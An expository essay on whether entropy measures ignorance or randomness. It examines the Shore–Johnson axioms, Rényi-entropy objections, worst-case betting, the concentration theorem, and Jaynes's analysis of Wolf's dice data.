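The usual argument for moving from measuring uncertainty to maximising it is that someone who adopts a distribution with lower entropy is pretending to know more than they do. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, makes this move an explicit axiom. He first derives log(q/p) as the information gained when the probability of a proposition rises from p to q, mainly by requiring that the total gain not depend on the intermediate steps. He then requires a reasoner to be "maximally conservative",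 that is, to choose the new distribution with the smallest average gain. For a reasoner who starts with equal probabilities, this is the maximum-entropy rule.

### The Shore–Johnson axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave an argument for the maximum entropy rule that doesn't start from a measure of uncertainty. They considered methods that take constraints and return a distribution, and required that different correct ways of setting up a problem lead to the same answer. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (Ferro, Pos and Somazzi, 2025) explains the resulting axioms for people who use the rule.

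The first axiom, uniqueness, requires the method to return one distribution. If the die problem had two equally good answers, we could not say how probable a six is. Permutation invariance requires that the names of the outcomes make no difference. If we paint letters over the spots on a die and rewrite the constraint to match, each face must keep its probability.

Subset independence concerns information about only some of the outcomes. Suppose we learn that throws of four or more average 5.2, and nothing else. We have learned nothing about the relative probabilities of ones, twos and threes, so given a throw of three or less, those faces should still be equally probable. We should also get the same relative probabilities for the high faces whether we solve the whole problem or a smaller one with only those three faces. A further axiom, maximality, requires a uniform distribution when there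 is no information. Shore and Johnson left it implicit because they worked with a more general rule that starts from a given distribution.

The remaining axiom, system independence, concerns two separate variables. Suppose a clerk knows that 40% of a warehouse's parcels are heavy and 30% are fragile, but has no information about any connection between the two. For the next parcel, the clerk can assign the two probabilities separately, as 0.4 and 0.3, or assign probabilities to the four combinations together. In the second case, the maximum-entropy rule gives 0.12 to "heavy and fragile", which is 0.4 × 0.3, and the other three combinations are products as well. Shore and Johnson required any acceptable method to give a joint answer equal to the product of the separate answers when neither the starting distribution nor the constraints connect the two systems.

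Jizba and Korbel (2018) report in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* that the first three axioms already imply that the method maximises a sum Σ g(p), for some unknown function g. At the maximum, the slope g′(p) equals a constant plus one term for each constraint. For the parcels, those are a term for weight and a term for fragility. But p is the product of a probability for weight and a probability for fragility, so g′ has to turn products into sums whatever the constraints are. Only a logarithm does that, so g(p) is −p log p, apart from a scale factor and terms that don't affect the maximum.

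Impressively, two such different starting points lead to the same formula. Others have reached it from axioms closer to everyday reasoning. In *Common sense and maximum entropy*, Paris (1998) claims that one principle of common sense is enough to determine the rule, within what he calls a rather narrow context.

### Guarding against the worst case

A third argument treats choosing a distribution as a bet. A forecaster announces probabilities for the faces of a die and receives a penalty equal to the surprise of the face that comes up, −log p, where p is the probability announced for that face. The forecaster knows that the die follows some distribution with an average of 4.5, but not which one.

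If the forecaster announces the maximum-entropy distribution, the expected penalty is 1.614 whatever the die's distribution is, because the penalty's expected value depends only on the average. This is also why the distribution has the greatest entropy. Any other announcement has a higher worst-case expected penalty, because if the die follows the maximum-entropy distribution, the expected penalty exceeds 1.614 by the relative entropy between the two distributions. For example, suppose the forecaster gives probability one half to six and one tenth to every other face. The expected penalty is only 1.498 if the die follows that distribution, but it is 2.303 if the die shows only fours and fives.

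Grünwald and Dawid's *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004) credits this result to the mathematician Flemming Topsøe, who described it in 1979. In Topsøe's version, the penalty is the length of a code word. Someone who knows only the average of the throws and must design a code to report them minimizes the worst-case expected length by designing the code for the maximum-entropy distribution.

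Jaynes would have objected to the premise that the die has a true but unknown distribution, but the argument works without it. In any series of throws that actually averages 4.5, the penalties for the maximum-entropy announcement average exactly 1.614, regardless of the order and proportions in which the faces appear.

Still, guarding against the worst case is not the same as being ignorant. Of two forecasters who know only the average, one may be cautious while the other backs a hunch that the die favours sixes, because they differ in their attitude to risk. The cautious policy also leaves out reasons too imprecise to state as a constraint, such as a vague memory that this workshop usually weights its dice towards six. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on the philosophy, and they warn that worst-case reasoning has problems of its own.

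The answer also depends on the penalty. Suppose instead that the forecaster's penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the six announced probabilities and the outcome, scored as 1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under broad conditions, each penalty has its own entropy, and that maximising it protects against the worst case for that penalty. For squared errors the entropy is 1 − Σ p², the quantity that failed Shannon's third condition. Its maximum for Jaynes's die gives the faces probabilities of 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310, so a six is less probable than Jaynes's 0.347. If maximum entropy expresses ignorance because it is the safest bet, then what counts as ignorance depends on how mistakes are penalised. A logarithmic penalty suits someone designing codes or repeatedly staking a share of their capital, but someone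 who merely wants to state what they don't know has no special reason to use it.

### Uffink's objection

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, reviewed the consistency arguments and concluded that the proofs of uniqueness are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The reasonable part of the assumptions, he argued, also allows methods that maximise a Rényi entropy:

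R_q = log(Σ p^q) / (1 − q), with q > 0

This family, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, has one member for each value of q. As q approaches 1, R_q approaches Shannon's entropy. Larger values of q give more weight to the common outcomes. With q = 2, the formula is −log Σ p², which is greatest exactly when 1 − Σ p² is greatest. This member therefore gives the same answer for the die as the squared-error penalty.

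The dispute is about system independence. Here are the clerk's four probabilities under Shannon's entropy and under the Rényi entropy with q = 2:

| Parcel | Shannon | Rényi, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy and fragile | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Heavy only | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Fragile only | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.42 | 0.40 |

In both columns, 40% of parcels are heavy and 30% are fragile. In the second, however, the two properties are connected, because a heavy parcel is fragile with probability 0.25 and a light one with probability 0.33.

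Shore and Johnson's proof rules out the second column by assuming that the joint answer is a product. Jizba and Korbel object that the axiom, as Shore and Johnson worded it, requires only that it should not matter whether we treat independent systems separately or together. They point out that having no information about a connection is different from knowing there is none. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) likewise describes the product as a hidden assumption that Shore and Johnson made inadvertently.

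Without that assumption, the axiom can be read in two ways. On one reading, we know that the systems are independent and consider only product distributions from the start. Every Rényi entropy then satisfies the axiom, because the sum of (uv)^q over all combinations is the sum of u^q times the sum of v^q, so maximising the joint entropy is the same as maximising the entropy of each system.

On the other reading, which Jizba and Korbel adopt, we don't know whether the systems are connected, and the joint answer only has to give each system the same probabilities as it would get on its own. They hold that every Rényi entropy passes this test too. The case q = 2 does so as long as no probability reaches zero, but q = 3 does not. For a three-sided die with an average of 2.36 and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, maximising the q = 3 entropy for the die alone gives a probability of 0.365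 for rolling a two, while maximising it for the die and the coin together gives 0.371. The full family therefore passes only on the first reading, where independence is part of the information.

### Replies and later disputes

Replying to Uffink in *Updating Probabilities*, the physicists Caticha and Giffin (2006) describe an older defence of the product that fits the ignorance reading well. If our starting distribution treats two systems as independent, and the new information gives no evidence against this, we have no reason to change our minds. The Rényi clerk starts with a uniform distribution over the four kinds of parcel, which makes weight irrelevant to fragility, but after learning two percentages treats heaviness as evidence against fragility. If 60% of parcels were heavy instead of 40%, the clerk would use the same rule and treat heaviness as evidence for fragility. It is hard to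 see how the percentages alone could justify either conclusion.

This seems the best answer to Uffink on behalf of the ignorance reading, though not a complete one. It assumes that the uniform starting distribution expresses a belief in independence, when it may only express the lack of any view on the matter. (Whether a single distribution can express the lack of a view is a separate question.)

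Caticha and Giffin preferred a new axiom, which treats independence as known and considers only product distributions. They say that applying this axiom to all independent systems selects Shannon's entropy. The axiom does require the same value of q for every system, since two independent systems with different values would have no common value for the pair. But it can't determine that value, because every Rényi entropy satisfies the axiom when we impose the product. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* adds a further requirement, consistency with the law of large numbers, by which observed frequencies settle near the probabilities in a long series of independent trials.

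*Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) argued that Rényi entropies are unsuitable for inference because they violate the Shore–Johnson axioms. *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019) replied that they satisfy the axioms when these are read properly. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) found that suitably relaxing Shannon's grouping condition leads to the same family of entropies as the weaker form of Shore and Johnson's axioms. The two classic arguments for Shannon's formula therefore share a weakness, since each needs a strong assumption about how parts combine.

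Jizba and Korbel also offer a case in which maximizing Shannon's entropy seems to introduce an unwarranted assumption. Two qubits, or two-state quantum systems, are entangled if no mixture of separately prepared qubits could produce the same statistics. Suppose we know only the average b of a particular joint measurement on the pair. For b between about 0.414 and 0.5, maximizing Shannon's entropy gives an entangled state, even though an unentangled state also has that average. Maximizing a Rényi entropy with q of 2 or more gives an unentangled state. The example shows that a distribution can be non-committal overall and still imply an answer to a particular question. It doesn't show that using Rényi entropies introduces fewer assumptions, since "not entangled" is also an answer. Nor does it test system independence directly, because the constraint concerns both qubits together.

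Ferro and colleagues extend the dispute to ecology and economics. They show that under the product requirement, the effective number of configurations multiplies when two systems combine, so it grows exponentially with size. Ten coins, for example, have 2¹⁰ configurations and twenty have 2²⁰. In some strongly interacting systems, the number grows more slowly or faster. If coins are magnetic and can stick together, for instance, we must also count all the possible clusters. Ferro and colleagues advise researchers to consider other entropies for such systems. A follower of Jaynes can reply that clusters belong in the list of possible states, which Jaynes assigned to physics in 1957, and that known interactions belong in the constraints. On that view, researchers who change the entropy are adding information implicitly when they ought to state it openly.

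Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025) move further from Jaynes by proposing to learn q from data. They add an axiom that a uniform distribution, which carries no information, must not favour any value of q. Rényi entropies satisfy it because they all equal log n when there are n equally probable outcomes. But a measure of what someone doesn't know should not need adjusting for each species. If observations can show that q should be 1.2 for one population of animals and 0.8 for another, then q describes the populations or how we sampled them.

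In the 2026 review, Korbel still holds that the product requirement adds the information that the systems are uncorrelated, and that we should not impose it when we know only constraints on each system. This is right about correlations in the world but less convincing for credences, because the clerk has to assign some probability to "heavy and fragile", and by choosing any number other than 0.12 the clerk treats one property as evidence about the other.

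### What the theorems establish

If a method of choosing distributions meets all of Shore and Johnson's axioms, including the product requirement, it must give the same answers as maximising −Σ p log p. Anyone who accepts that requirement therefore has a strong reason to use Shannon's entropy, but it is consistent to reject it and use another entropy.

Neither choice settles what entropy measures. We can accept the axioms as rules for credences, because we should not invent connections we have no evidence for, or as descriptions of processes. For example, if two dice are shaken separately and thoroughly, the chance of each joint result is the product of the individual chances, and renaming the faces doesn't change how the dice fall. The same proof then yields the same formula without referring to anyone's ignorance. Shannon's conditions also allow both readings, since "uncertainty" can refer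 to a person waiting for a message or to the variability of the source that sends it.

Caticha and Giffin defend the maximum-entropy method as the only right way to revise beliefs, yet they write that "Entropy needs no interpretation", whether as disorder, uncertainty or amount of information. They say we only need to know how to use it.

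## The case that entropy measures randomness

A defender of the randomness reading can argue from outcomes, whereas Shannon's conditions and the Shore–Johnson axioms concern what a reasonable person should assume. Some overall results can come about in far more ways than others, and a process that doesn't favour any particular way will almost always produce one of those results. On this view, the maximum-entropy rule works for the same reason that a well-shuffled pack of cards almost never comes out in order.

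### Counting sequences

Suppose we toss a die N times, and the six faces come up n₁, n₂, … n₆ times. The number of different sequences with these counts is the multiplicity

W = N!/(n₁! n₂! … n₆!)

There are N! ways to order N tosses, but swapping one six for another leaves the sequence unchanged, so we divide N! by the number of ways to rearrange each face's tosses among themselves. With k possible outcomes, the denominator is n_1! n_2! ⋯ n_k!, where n_i is the number of tosses that gave outcome i.

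The table shows four ways twenty tosses can average 4.5. The first three have the same proportions as the distributions compared earlier with Jaynes's solution, and the last is close to his maximum-entropy probabilities.

| Ones, twos, … sixes | Entropy of the frequencies | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.693 | 184,756 |
| 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.386 | 11.7 billion |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 1.498 | 21.0 billion |
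| 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 1.609 | 168 billion |

Multiplicity rises with entropy, and for long series the two are almost the same thing. Stirling's approximation for large n is log n! ≈ n log n − n. Applying it to each factorial gives

log W ≈ N log N − N − Σ (nᵢ log nᵢ − nᵢ)

Since the counts add up to N, the terms without logarithms cancel. Writing fᵢ for the frequency nᵢ/N, we get

log W ≈ −N Σ fᵢ log fᵢ

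so (1/N) log W approaches H, the entropy of the frequencies. Twenty tosses are too few for a good approximation. In the last row of the table, (1/N) log W is 1.29 and the entropy is 1.609. But for 2,000 tosses in the same proportions, (1/N) log W is already 1.600.

If one frequency distribution's entropy is higher than another's by ΔH, it can therefore arise in about exp(NΔH) times as many ways. The third row's proportions have an entropy 0.116 below the maximum for an average of 4.5. In twenty tosses, the last row's counts can arise from only eight times as many sequences as the third row's. In 1,000 tosses, the maximum-entropy frequencies can arise from about 10⁵⁰ times as many sequences as the third row's proportions.

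Jaynes presented this result in 1968 to answer critics who said his probabilities had no connection with frequencies. He considered it a bonus, since he thought the rule applied whether or not anyone repeated an experiment. A defender of the randomness reading can treat it as the whole explanation. Niven (2007), in *Combinatorial Information Theory*, argues that counting is the most basic foundation for entropy. Axioms can be disputed, on this view, but counting yields the formula, as an approximation to log W, and explains why we should maximise it, because the maximum is the result that can happen in the most ways. Counting also shows when a different formula is needed. The one above applies to trials that we can tell apart. Photons can't be told apart, so physicists count their arrangements differently and get a different entropy. Niven would interpret the many rival entropies the same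 way, by asking what is being counted in each case.

### The concentration theorem

Even if one frequency distribution can be produced by far more sequences than another, this doesn't show that most sequences have frequencies with near-maximum entropy, because very many distributions have entropy slightly below the maximum. Jaynes therefore calculated what share of all sequences have frequencies with entropy close to the maximum.

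Let p be the maximum-entropy distribution for an average of 4.5. For any frequencies f with the same average, H(p) − H(f) equals the relative entropy of f with respect to p. When f is close to p, this is approximately

ΔH ≈ ½ Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ

The number of sequences is proportional to exp(−NΔH), so it falls off around p like a bell curve, and the curve gets narrower as N grows. The six frequencies have to satisfy two equations, which leaves them four independent directions in which to vary. Adding up the bell curve in four dimensions gives the share of sequences whose entropy is more than ΔH below the maximum:

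share ≈ (1 + x) exp(−x), where x = NΔH

This share is 5% when x is 4.74, which for 1,000 tosses means a ΔH of 0.0047. So of all 1,000-toss sequences with an average of 4.5, about 95% have frequencies whose entropy lies between 1.609 and 1.614. The frequencies also vary little. In about 95% of the sequences, the number of sixes is between 327 and 368. With other numbers of outcomes and constraints, the factor multiplying the exponential changes, but *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell* shows that the share still shrinks mainly as exp(−NΔH).

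Jaynes found the theorem by chance. In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1989), which he wrote in 1979, he recalled rechecking calculations about Rudolph Wolf's dice records. He noticed that NΔH was always half of chi-squared, the usual statistical measure of how far counts depart from a prediction. The approximation for ΔH above explains why, since chi-squared is N Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ.

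His version was an approximation for long series, and it assumed that the average matches the required value exactly. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, work out how many trials are enough for a chosen accuracy, and they let the constraint hold approximately. Some tolerance is needed because the constraint can't always be met exactly. An odd number of tosses can't average 4.5. But if we accept any average from 4.4 to 4.6, most of the accepted sequences will have averages near 4.4, because sequences become more numerous as the average approaches 3.5. The tolerance therefore has to be small compared with the error we will allow in the frequencies.

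### What happens when fair dice average 4.5

Sanov's theorem, named after the mathematician Ivan Sanov, turns the count into a probability. Suppose that the tosses are independent and the faces have chances q₁ to q₆. Any single sequence with frequencies f then has probability exp(N Σ fᵢ log qᵢ). Multiplying by the number of such sequences, about exp(NH), gives

P(f) ≈ exp(−N Σ fᵢ log(fᵢ/qᵢ))

The sum is the relative entropy of f with respect to q, so frequencies become exponentially less probable the further they are from the chances. For a set of frequency distributions, such as all those with an average of at least 4.5, the member closest to q almost entirely determines the set's probability. This is because a thousand tosses of a die allow only about eight trillion different sets of counts, which is very few compared with factors like 10⁵⁰. Sanov's theorem makes this precise: (1/N) log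 P approaches minus the smallest relative entropy in the set.

A distribution's relative entropy with respect to a fair die is log 6 − H, where H is the distribution's entropy. Among distributions with an average of 4.5 or more, the closest to the fair die is therefore the one with the greatest entropy. Its relative entropy is 1.792 − 1.614, or 0.178, so the probability that 1,000 tosses of a fair die average 4.5 or more is less than one in 10⁷⁷.

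If this happens, it almost certainly happens in the way that has the most sequences. In 1981 Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover proved the conditional limit theorem, a related result for single tosses. Suppose that someone tosses a fair die N times and tells us only that the average was exactly 4.5. With two tosses, the possible sequences are 3-6, 6-3, 4-5 and 5-4, so the probability that the first toss was a six is 0.25. With four tosses, 25 of the 80 possible sequences start with a six, which gives 0.313. With ten tosses the probability is 0.334, and as N grows it approaches Jaynes's 0.347.

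Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, extends the theorem from the first toss to the first m tosses, provided that m is a vanishing fraction of N. Those tosses behave almost like independent tosses of a die with the maximum-entropy probabilities. He also shows that if such a die would pass a test with a probability that approaches one fast enough as N grows, the whole series passes it too. Suppose we learn that half the tosses were fours and half were fives. In nearly all the sequences that fit, fours follow fives about as often as they follow fours, although the tosses can't be fully independent when their totals are fixed. This comes close to proving the step that Smith left unproved, that a series with no pattern except a fixed average has maximum entropy.

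However, the conditional limit theorem doesn't answer Jaynes's question, because it concerns a toss that contributed to the average, and he asked about the next one. If the die is fair and the tosses are independent, the next toss has a one-sixth chance of being a six, whatever the earlier tosses averaged.

### A shortcut for exact calculation

The statistician Cosma Shalizi takes results like these to show why the rule works and how little it explains. If we draw many very large samples from a uniform distribution and keep only those with the required averages, nearly all of them will have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy distribution. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, concludes that the rule is a "short-cut for exact probability calculations" that works in special circumstances, not a law of inductive logic.

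He traces the calculation to Boltzmann. Suppose that a small system shares a fixed total energy U with a very large environment, and that all their joint states are equally probable. The probability of a state of the small system with energy E is then proportional to the number of environment states with the remaining energy, U − E. If S is the logarithm of that number, the probability is proportional to exp(S(U − E)). Because E is tiny compared with U, S(U − E) is close to S(U) − ES′(U), where S′ is the slope of S. The probability is therefore proportional to exp(−S′E), which is Gibbs's canonical distribution. This derivation doesn't involve maximising an entropy or considering anyone's state of knowledge. The first toss of a long series is like the small system, and the other tosses are like its environment.

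Shalizi objects to applying the rule where these conditions don't hold. A physicist can measure the temperature and pressure of a gas but not its individual molecules, whereas a statistician usually has a record of every case. If the statistician imposes all the observed frequencies as constraints, the rule returns those same frequencies. Keeping only the average means assuming that the other details don't matter, which may be sensible but isn't logically necessary. Matching an average can also mislead. In some models of random networks, nearly all the probability lies on networks with either many links or few. The rule can make the model's average equal the observed number of links, yet the model will almost never produce a network with that number.

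These objections apply to the rule as a general method of statistics. They are weaker against Jaynes's use of it for someone who knows only an average, since that person has no further details to discard. But Shalizi also finds no reason in logic or probability theory to require the expected value to match an observed one, and that objection applies to the die as well.

### Fluctuations that cancel

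The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has a broader explanation of why maximum-entropy distributions are common. In *The Common Patterns of Nature* (Frank, 2009), he notes that most things biologists observe result from many small processes, whose effects mostly cancel. The overall pattern preserves only a few averages and is as random as those averages allow.

The normal distribution is his best example. If we add n independent quantities with the same distribution and rescale the total to keep the variance the same, the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The workshop's die is lopsided because it favours sixes, but the total of 100 tosses is only a tenth as lopsided. Other features of the shape disappear too, leaving only the mean and the variance. By the central limit theorem, the distribution approaches the normal curve, which has the greatest entropy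 of all distributions with a given variance. The theorem also covers many sums of unequal quantities, as long as none of them dominates. In such cases a process drives entropy to its maximum, regardless of what anyone knows about it.

Other averages lead to other curves. When many particles share a fixed amount of energy, their collisions erase all information about how much each one started with, but they can't change the total. Only the average is preserved, and Frank derives an exponential distribution of energies from it. When the average of a quantity's logarithm is preserved instead, he derives a power law, like the one that describes large fortunes. Under this law, the number of people with a fortune of a given size falls by the same factor each time the size doubles.

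Frank (2014), in *How to read probability distributions as statements about process*, credits Jaynes with two of his ideas, the dissipation of information and the constraint by average values. But Frank means information that the processes themselves destroy before anyone makes an observation, whereas Jaynes meant information that a reasoner lacks. Frank also adds a theory of measurement scales. If growth multiplies a plant's size by many small factors, for example, the fluctuations cancel on a logarithmic scale, so the logarithm of size follows a normal curve. He later gave scales a larger role, arguing in *The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) that the common distributions follow from requiring that certain changes of scale leave the pattern the same, without any need to maximise entropy.

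Frank's account supports Jaynes's warning about the Poisson formula. Frank points out that many nonrandom processes also add up to a Poisson pattern, so a match with the formula rules out very little.

It is hard to know which averages will survive. Frank holds that a count of successes follows the binomial distribution, the usual formula for repeated coin tosses, if the average number of successes is the only other information, even if the chance of success varies from trial to trial. Suppose that 100 patients each have a chance of one half of recovering. The number of recoveries averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If fifty patients instead have a chance of 0.2 and fifty have a chance of 0.8, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation is 4. The differences between patients still affect the spread, although the total is the sum of many small contributions. (If we drew each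 patient's chance at random from the two values, the standard deviation would be 5 again.) So details other than the average don't always cancel. Mathematicians have to prove that they do for each kind of process. Where they have, as with the central limit theorem, entropy describes the pattern that the proof explains.

### Are the sequences equally probable?

The concentration theorem is a statement about counting. Oikonomou and Grünwald stress that in their version, which puts balls into bins, "there are no probabilities anywhere". To get from "95% of the sequences" to "a probability of 95%", we have to assume that the sequences are equally probable.

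On the randomness reading, this is a claim about the die and can be false. Suppose a die repeats its previous face half the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary fair die. Each face still has a chance of one sixth on any given toss, but sequences with many repetitions are more probable than others. Among long series that average 4.5, the share of sixes now gathers around 0.367 instead of 0.347. Which number is right depends on how the die behaves, which we can find out by tossing it.

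The workshop's die is a stronger example. It shows six half the time, so an average of 4.5 is normal for it. The maximum-entropy frequencies still have the most sequences, but this die has less than one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing them in 1,000 tosses. This is awkward for anyone who wants to justify Jaynes's answer by counting sequences. A fair die has less than one chance in 10⁷⁷ of averaging 4.5 over 1,000 tosses, so anyone who hears of such an average should conclude that the die is loaded or the thrower skilled, and then no longer has any reason to think that the sequences were equally probable.

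Jaynes understood the assumption differently. In 1968 he considered n trials that can each succeed or fail, where we know only that the expected number of successes is np. He applied the maximum-entropy rule to all 2ⁿ possible sequences at once. The solution gives each sequence with r successes the probability

pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

which is the standard formula for independent trials. He concluded that the trials come out independent because the information said nothing about any connection between them. If we also know how often each pair of results occurs in succession, the rule leads to probabilities in which each result depends on the one before, as with the die that has a memory. On this view, 0.347 is the right answer for someone who has heard nothing of the memory, and 0.367 for someone who has.

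Jaynes claimed only that the predicted distribution is by far the most likely one if the information includes "all the constraints actually operative in the random experiment", not that the first person's answer would match the tosses. He added that the ordinary theory of independent trials needs the same proviso, since its predictions also fail if the trials are connected. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands more of his rule than of other probability calculations. But it means the concentration theorem can't give the ignorance reading independent support. Jaynes obtains the equal probabilities of the sequences from the maximum-entropy rule, so he can't also use them to justify it.

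It is also not obvious that someone who knows nothing about a die should treat all sequences as equally probable. Van Enk considers a person who starts with a uniform distribution over the possible chances of the die and then learns that a very long series averaged 4.5. For this person, the probability of a particular sequence is proportional to n₁! n₂! … n₆!. This product is also the denominator of the multiplicity W, so the two cancel and every set of counts is as probable as any other. The probabilities for the six faces are then 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.262 and 0.342. The last is close to Jaynes's 0.347, but the share of sixes has a standard deviation of 0.196. If all sequences are equally probable, that standard deviation is only about 0.010 for 1,000 tosses, and it shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer. So the sharp peak comes from assuming that all sequences are equally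 probable, and a person can be ignorant about a die without assuming that.

Frank moves between the two interpretations without saying so. To derive the binomial distribution, he treats every combination of successes and failures as equally probable because we have no information that distinguishes them. He then goes from this premise about what an observer knows to a conclusion about what will happen, that the observations "will follow" the distribution.

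### Wallis's boxes

The same ambiguity appears in an argument that Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes in 1962 and that Jaynes included in his book. The argument uses counting to justify the rule even for events that happen only once, without relying on Shannon's conditions or assuming that entropy measures uncertainty.

Suppose we have to assign probabilities to the six faces of Jaynes's die. We divide the total probability into 1,000 units, each worth 0.001, and set out six boxes of equal size, one for each face. A blindfolded person throws the units into the boxes, so that each unit is equally likely to land in any of them. If 347 units land in the box for six, that face gets a probability of 0.347. If the resulting distribution doesn't have an average of 4.5, we discard it and start again. The distribution most likely to result is the one with the greatest W. As we use more and smaller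 units, it approaches the maximum-entropy distribution.

Wallis's argument uses imagined random throws to distribute credence among the faces of a die without favouring any of them, as the ignorance reading requires. These throws have no connection with how the die falls. The argument depends on what random throwing tends to produce, but that doesn't show that entropy measures randomness here.

The ignorance reading has to account for the details of the procedure, though. Each unit lands independently of the others, which is why W matters. If every division of the units among the boxes were equally likely, no distribution would stand out, and we would be back with van Enk's wide spread. We also choose the number of units, and as with tosses, the maximum-entropy distribution's advantage over its rivals grows with that number. We have reason to keep making the units smaller, since probabilities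 shouldn't have to be multiples of some fixed amount, but that reason has nothing to do with how much anyone knows about the die. Finally, the boxes have to be equal in size. If the box for six were twice as wide as the others, the procedure would minimise relative entropy with respect to the widths, and we can't tell from the blindfold which widths are fair.

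## Does the rule predict observed frequencies?

Someone who applies the rule knowing only the average of the workshop's die will expect about 347 sixes in 1,000 tosses, but will see about 500. A defender of the randomness reading must then withdraw a claim about the die, whereas a follower of Jaynes concludes only that some information was missing. Jaynes said in 1968 that the rule is most useful when its predictions fail.

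### Mr. A and Mr. B

Jaynes imagined two people watching the same experiment. Mr. A knows the averages of two quantities, and Mr. B knows those two and a third. Each adopts the maximum-entropy distribution that fits what he knows. Mr. B's entropy can't be higher than Mr. A's, because every distribution that fits Mr. B's information also fits Mr. A's.

In a simpler version, Mr. A is the visitor to the workshop, who knows only that the average is 4.5. Mr. B also knows that six comes up half the time. The other five faces must then average 3, and entropy is greatest when each has a probability of 0.1, so Mr. B arrives at the die's actual probabilities.

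If Mr. B had instead heard that 34.7% of tosses are sixes, as Mr. A already predicted, the multiplier for the extra constraint would be zero and their distributions would be the same. Nobody therefore has to check in advance whether two pieces of information overlap. If he had heard that 80% are sixes, the average would have to be at least 5, which contradicts the given average of 4.5, so the equations would have no solution.

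Once the tossing starts, Mr. A turns out to be wrong about the sixes, but Mr. B had no guarantee of being right. His information also fits a die that shows six half the time, and one and five a quarter of the time each. So Jaynes claimed that the predicted frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely only when the information includes every constraint at work in the experiment. If the frequencies keep disagreeing with the prediction however long the experiment lasts, the calculation has left out some constraint, and the pattern of the disagreement is a clue to what it is. Mr. A sees more sixes than he predicted, so he should look for something that favours six.

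He learns less when the prediction agrees with the observed frequencies than when it doesn't. Agreement shows that any further constraints don't change the frequencies, but they may still affect something else. Someone who knows nothing about the die with a memory will correctly predict that each face comes up a sixth of the time, and will never learn of the memory from the frequencies.

Kuić concludes that among a large number of systems prepared under identical constraints, the frequencies correspond to the maximum-entropy probabilities. This holds if the calculation includes every constraint on the systems. A thousand dice from the workshop all have an average of 4.5, but if we toss each of them once, about half will show six, which is more than the rule predicts from the average alone.

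Jaynes suggested using a prediction's spread to judge how far to trust it. In his crystal example, the chance that an impurity atom reflects a passing neutron depends on sin²(kx), where x is the atom's position. When cos(kx) averages 0.3, the rule estimates sin²(kx) at 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the estimate is not very informative. When cos(kx) averages 0.95, the estimate is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12. For the measurable properties of a gas, the spread is typically about one part in 10¹², and Jaynes gave this as the reason the rule succeeds there. But the spread is calculated from the same information as the prediction. Over 1,000 tosses, Mr. A's distribution has a sharp peak, so he could be very confident about the number of sixes and still be wrong by more than 130.

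### Wolf's dice

Jaynes tried the method on data from the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times around the middle of the 19th century and recorded every result. According to *Wolf's Dice*, which takes the data from Jaynes, a fair die should show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of about 53, but Wolf's white die showed six 3,932 times.

In 1978 Jaynes suggested two physical imperfections that this die might have. One comes from the spots. Hollowing them out removes more material from the six than from the one on the opposite side, so the centre of gravity moves towards the one and the six lands on top more often. Jaynes represented this effect by the number of spots showing minus 3.5, which averaged 0.0983 in Wolf's tosses and would average zero for a fair die.

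The other imperfection is the die's shape. It is fairly easy to cut two dimensions of a cube to the same length, but harder to match the third. Threes and fours, which are on opposite sides, were rare in Wolf's record. Jaynes inferred that the die was slightly too long in that direction, since a long block seldom comes to rest standing on its end. The quantity that measures this effect is 1 when the die shows one, two, five or six, and −2 when it shows three or four. Its average was 0.1393, whereas a fair die would again give zero.

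With both averages as constraints, the rule makes each probability proportional to exp(λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the two quantities. Solving for the multipliers gives λ₁ ≈ 0.032 and λ₂ ≈ 0.072. The table compares Wolf's counts with the predictions before and after each constraint, and the last row gives the chi-squared misfit.

| Face | Wolf's count | Fair die | Spots | Spots and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
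| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 3,272 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 3,384 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,621 | 3,852 |
| Chi-squared | | 271 | 199 | 9.4 |

Someone who knew only the average number of spots would have expected 3,384 fours, about ten standard deviations more than Wolf recorded. They would also have expected too many threes. This is the kind of clue Jaynes had in mind, since it points to the shape of the die. The shape matters more than the spots, and using it as the only constraint would bring chi-squared down to 72.

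Whether a chi-squared of 9.4 is low enough depends on how many of the six frequencies can vary independently. They must add up to 1 and match two averages, which leaves three. With three, chance alone would produce a value of 9.4 or more only about 2.5% of the time, which suggests that the die had a third, smaller defect. Jaynes had argued in 1978 for counting five, which would raise that probability to almost 10%. A year later he called that argument "hastily concocted" and admitted that it bothered him.

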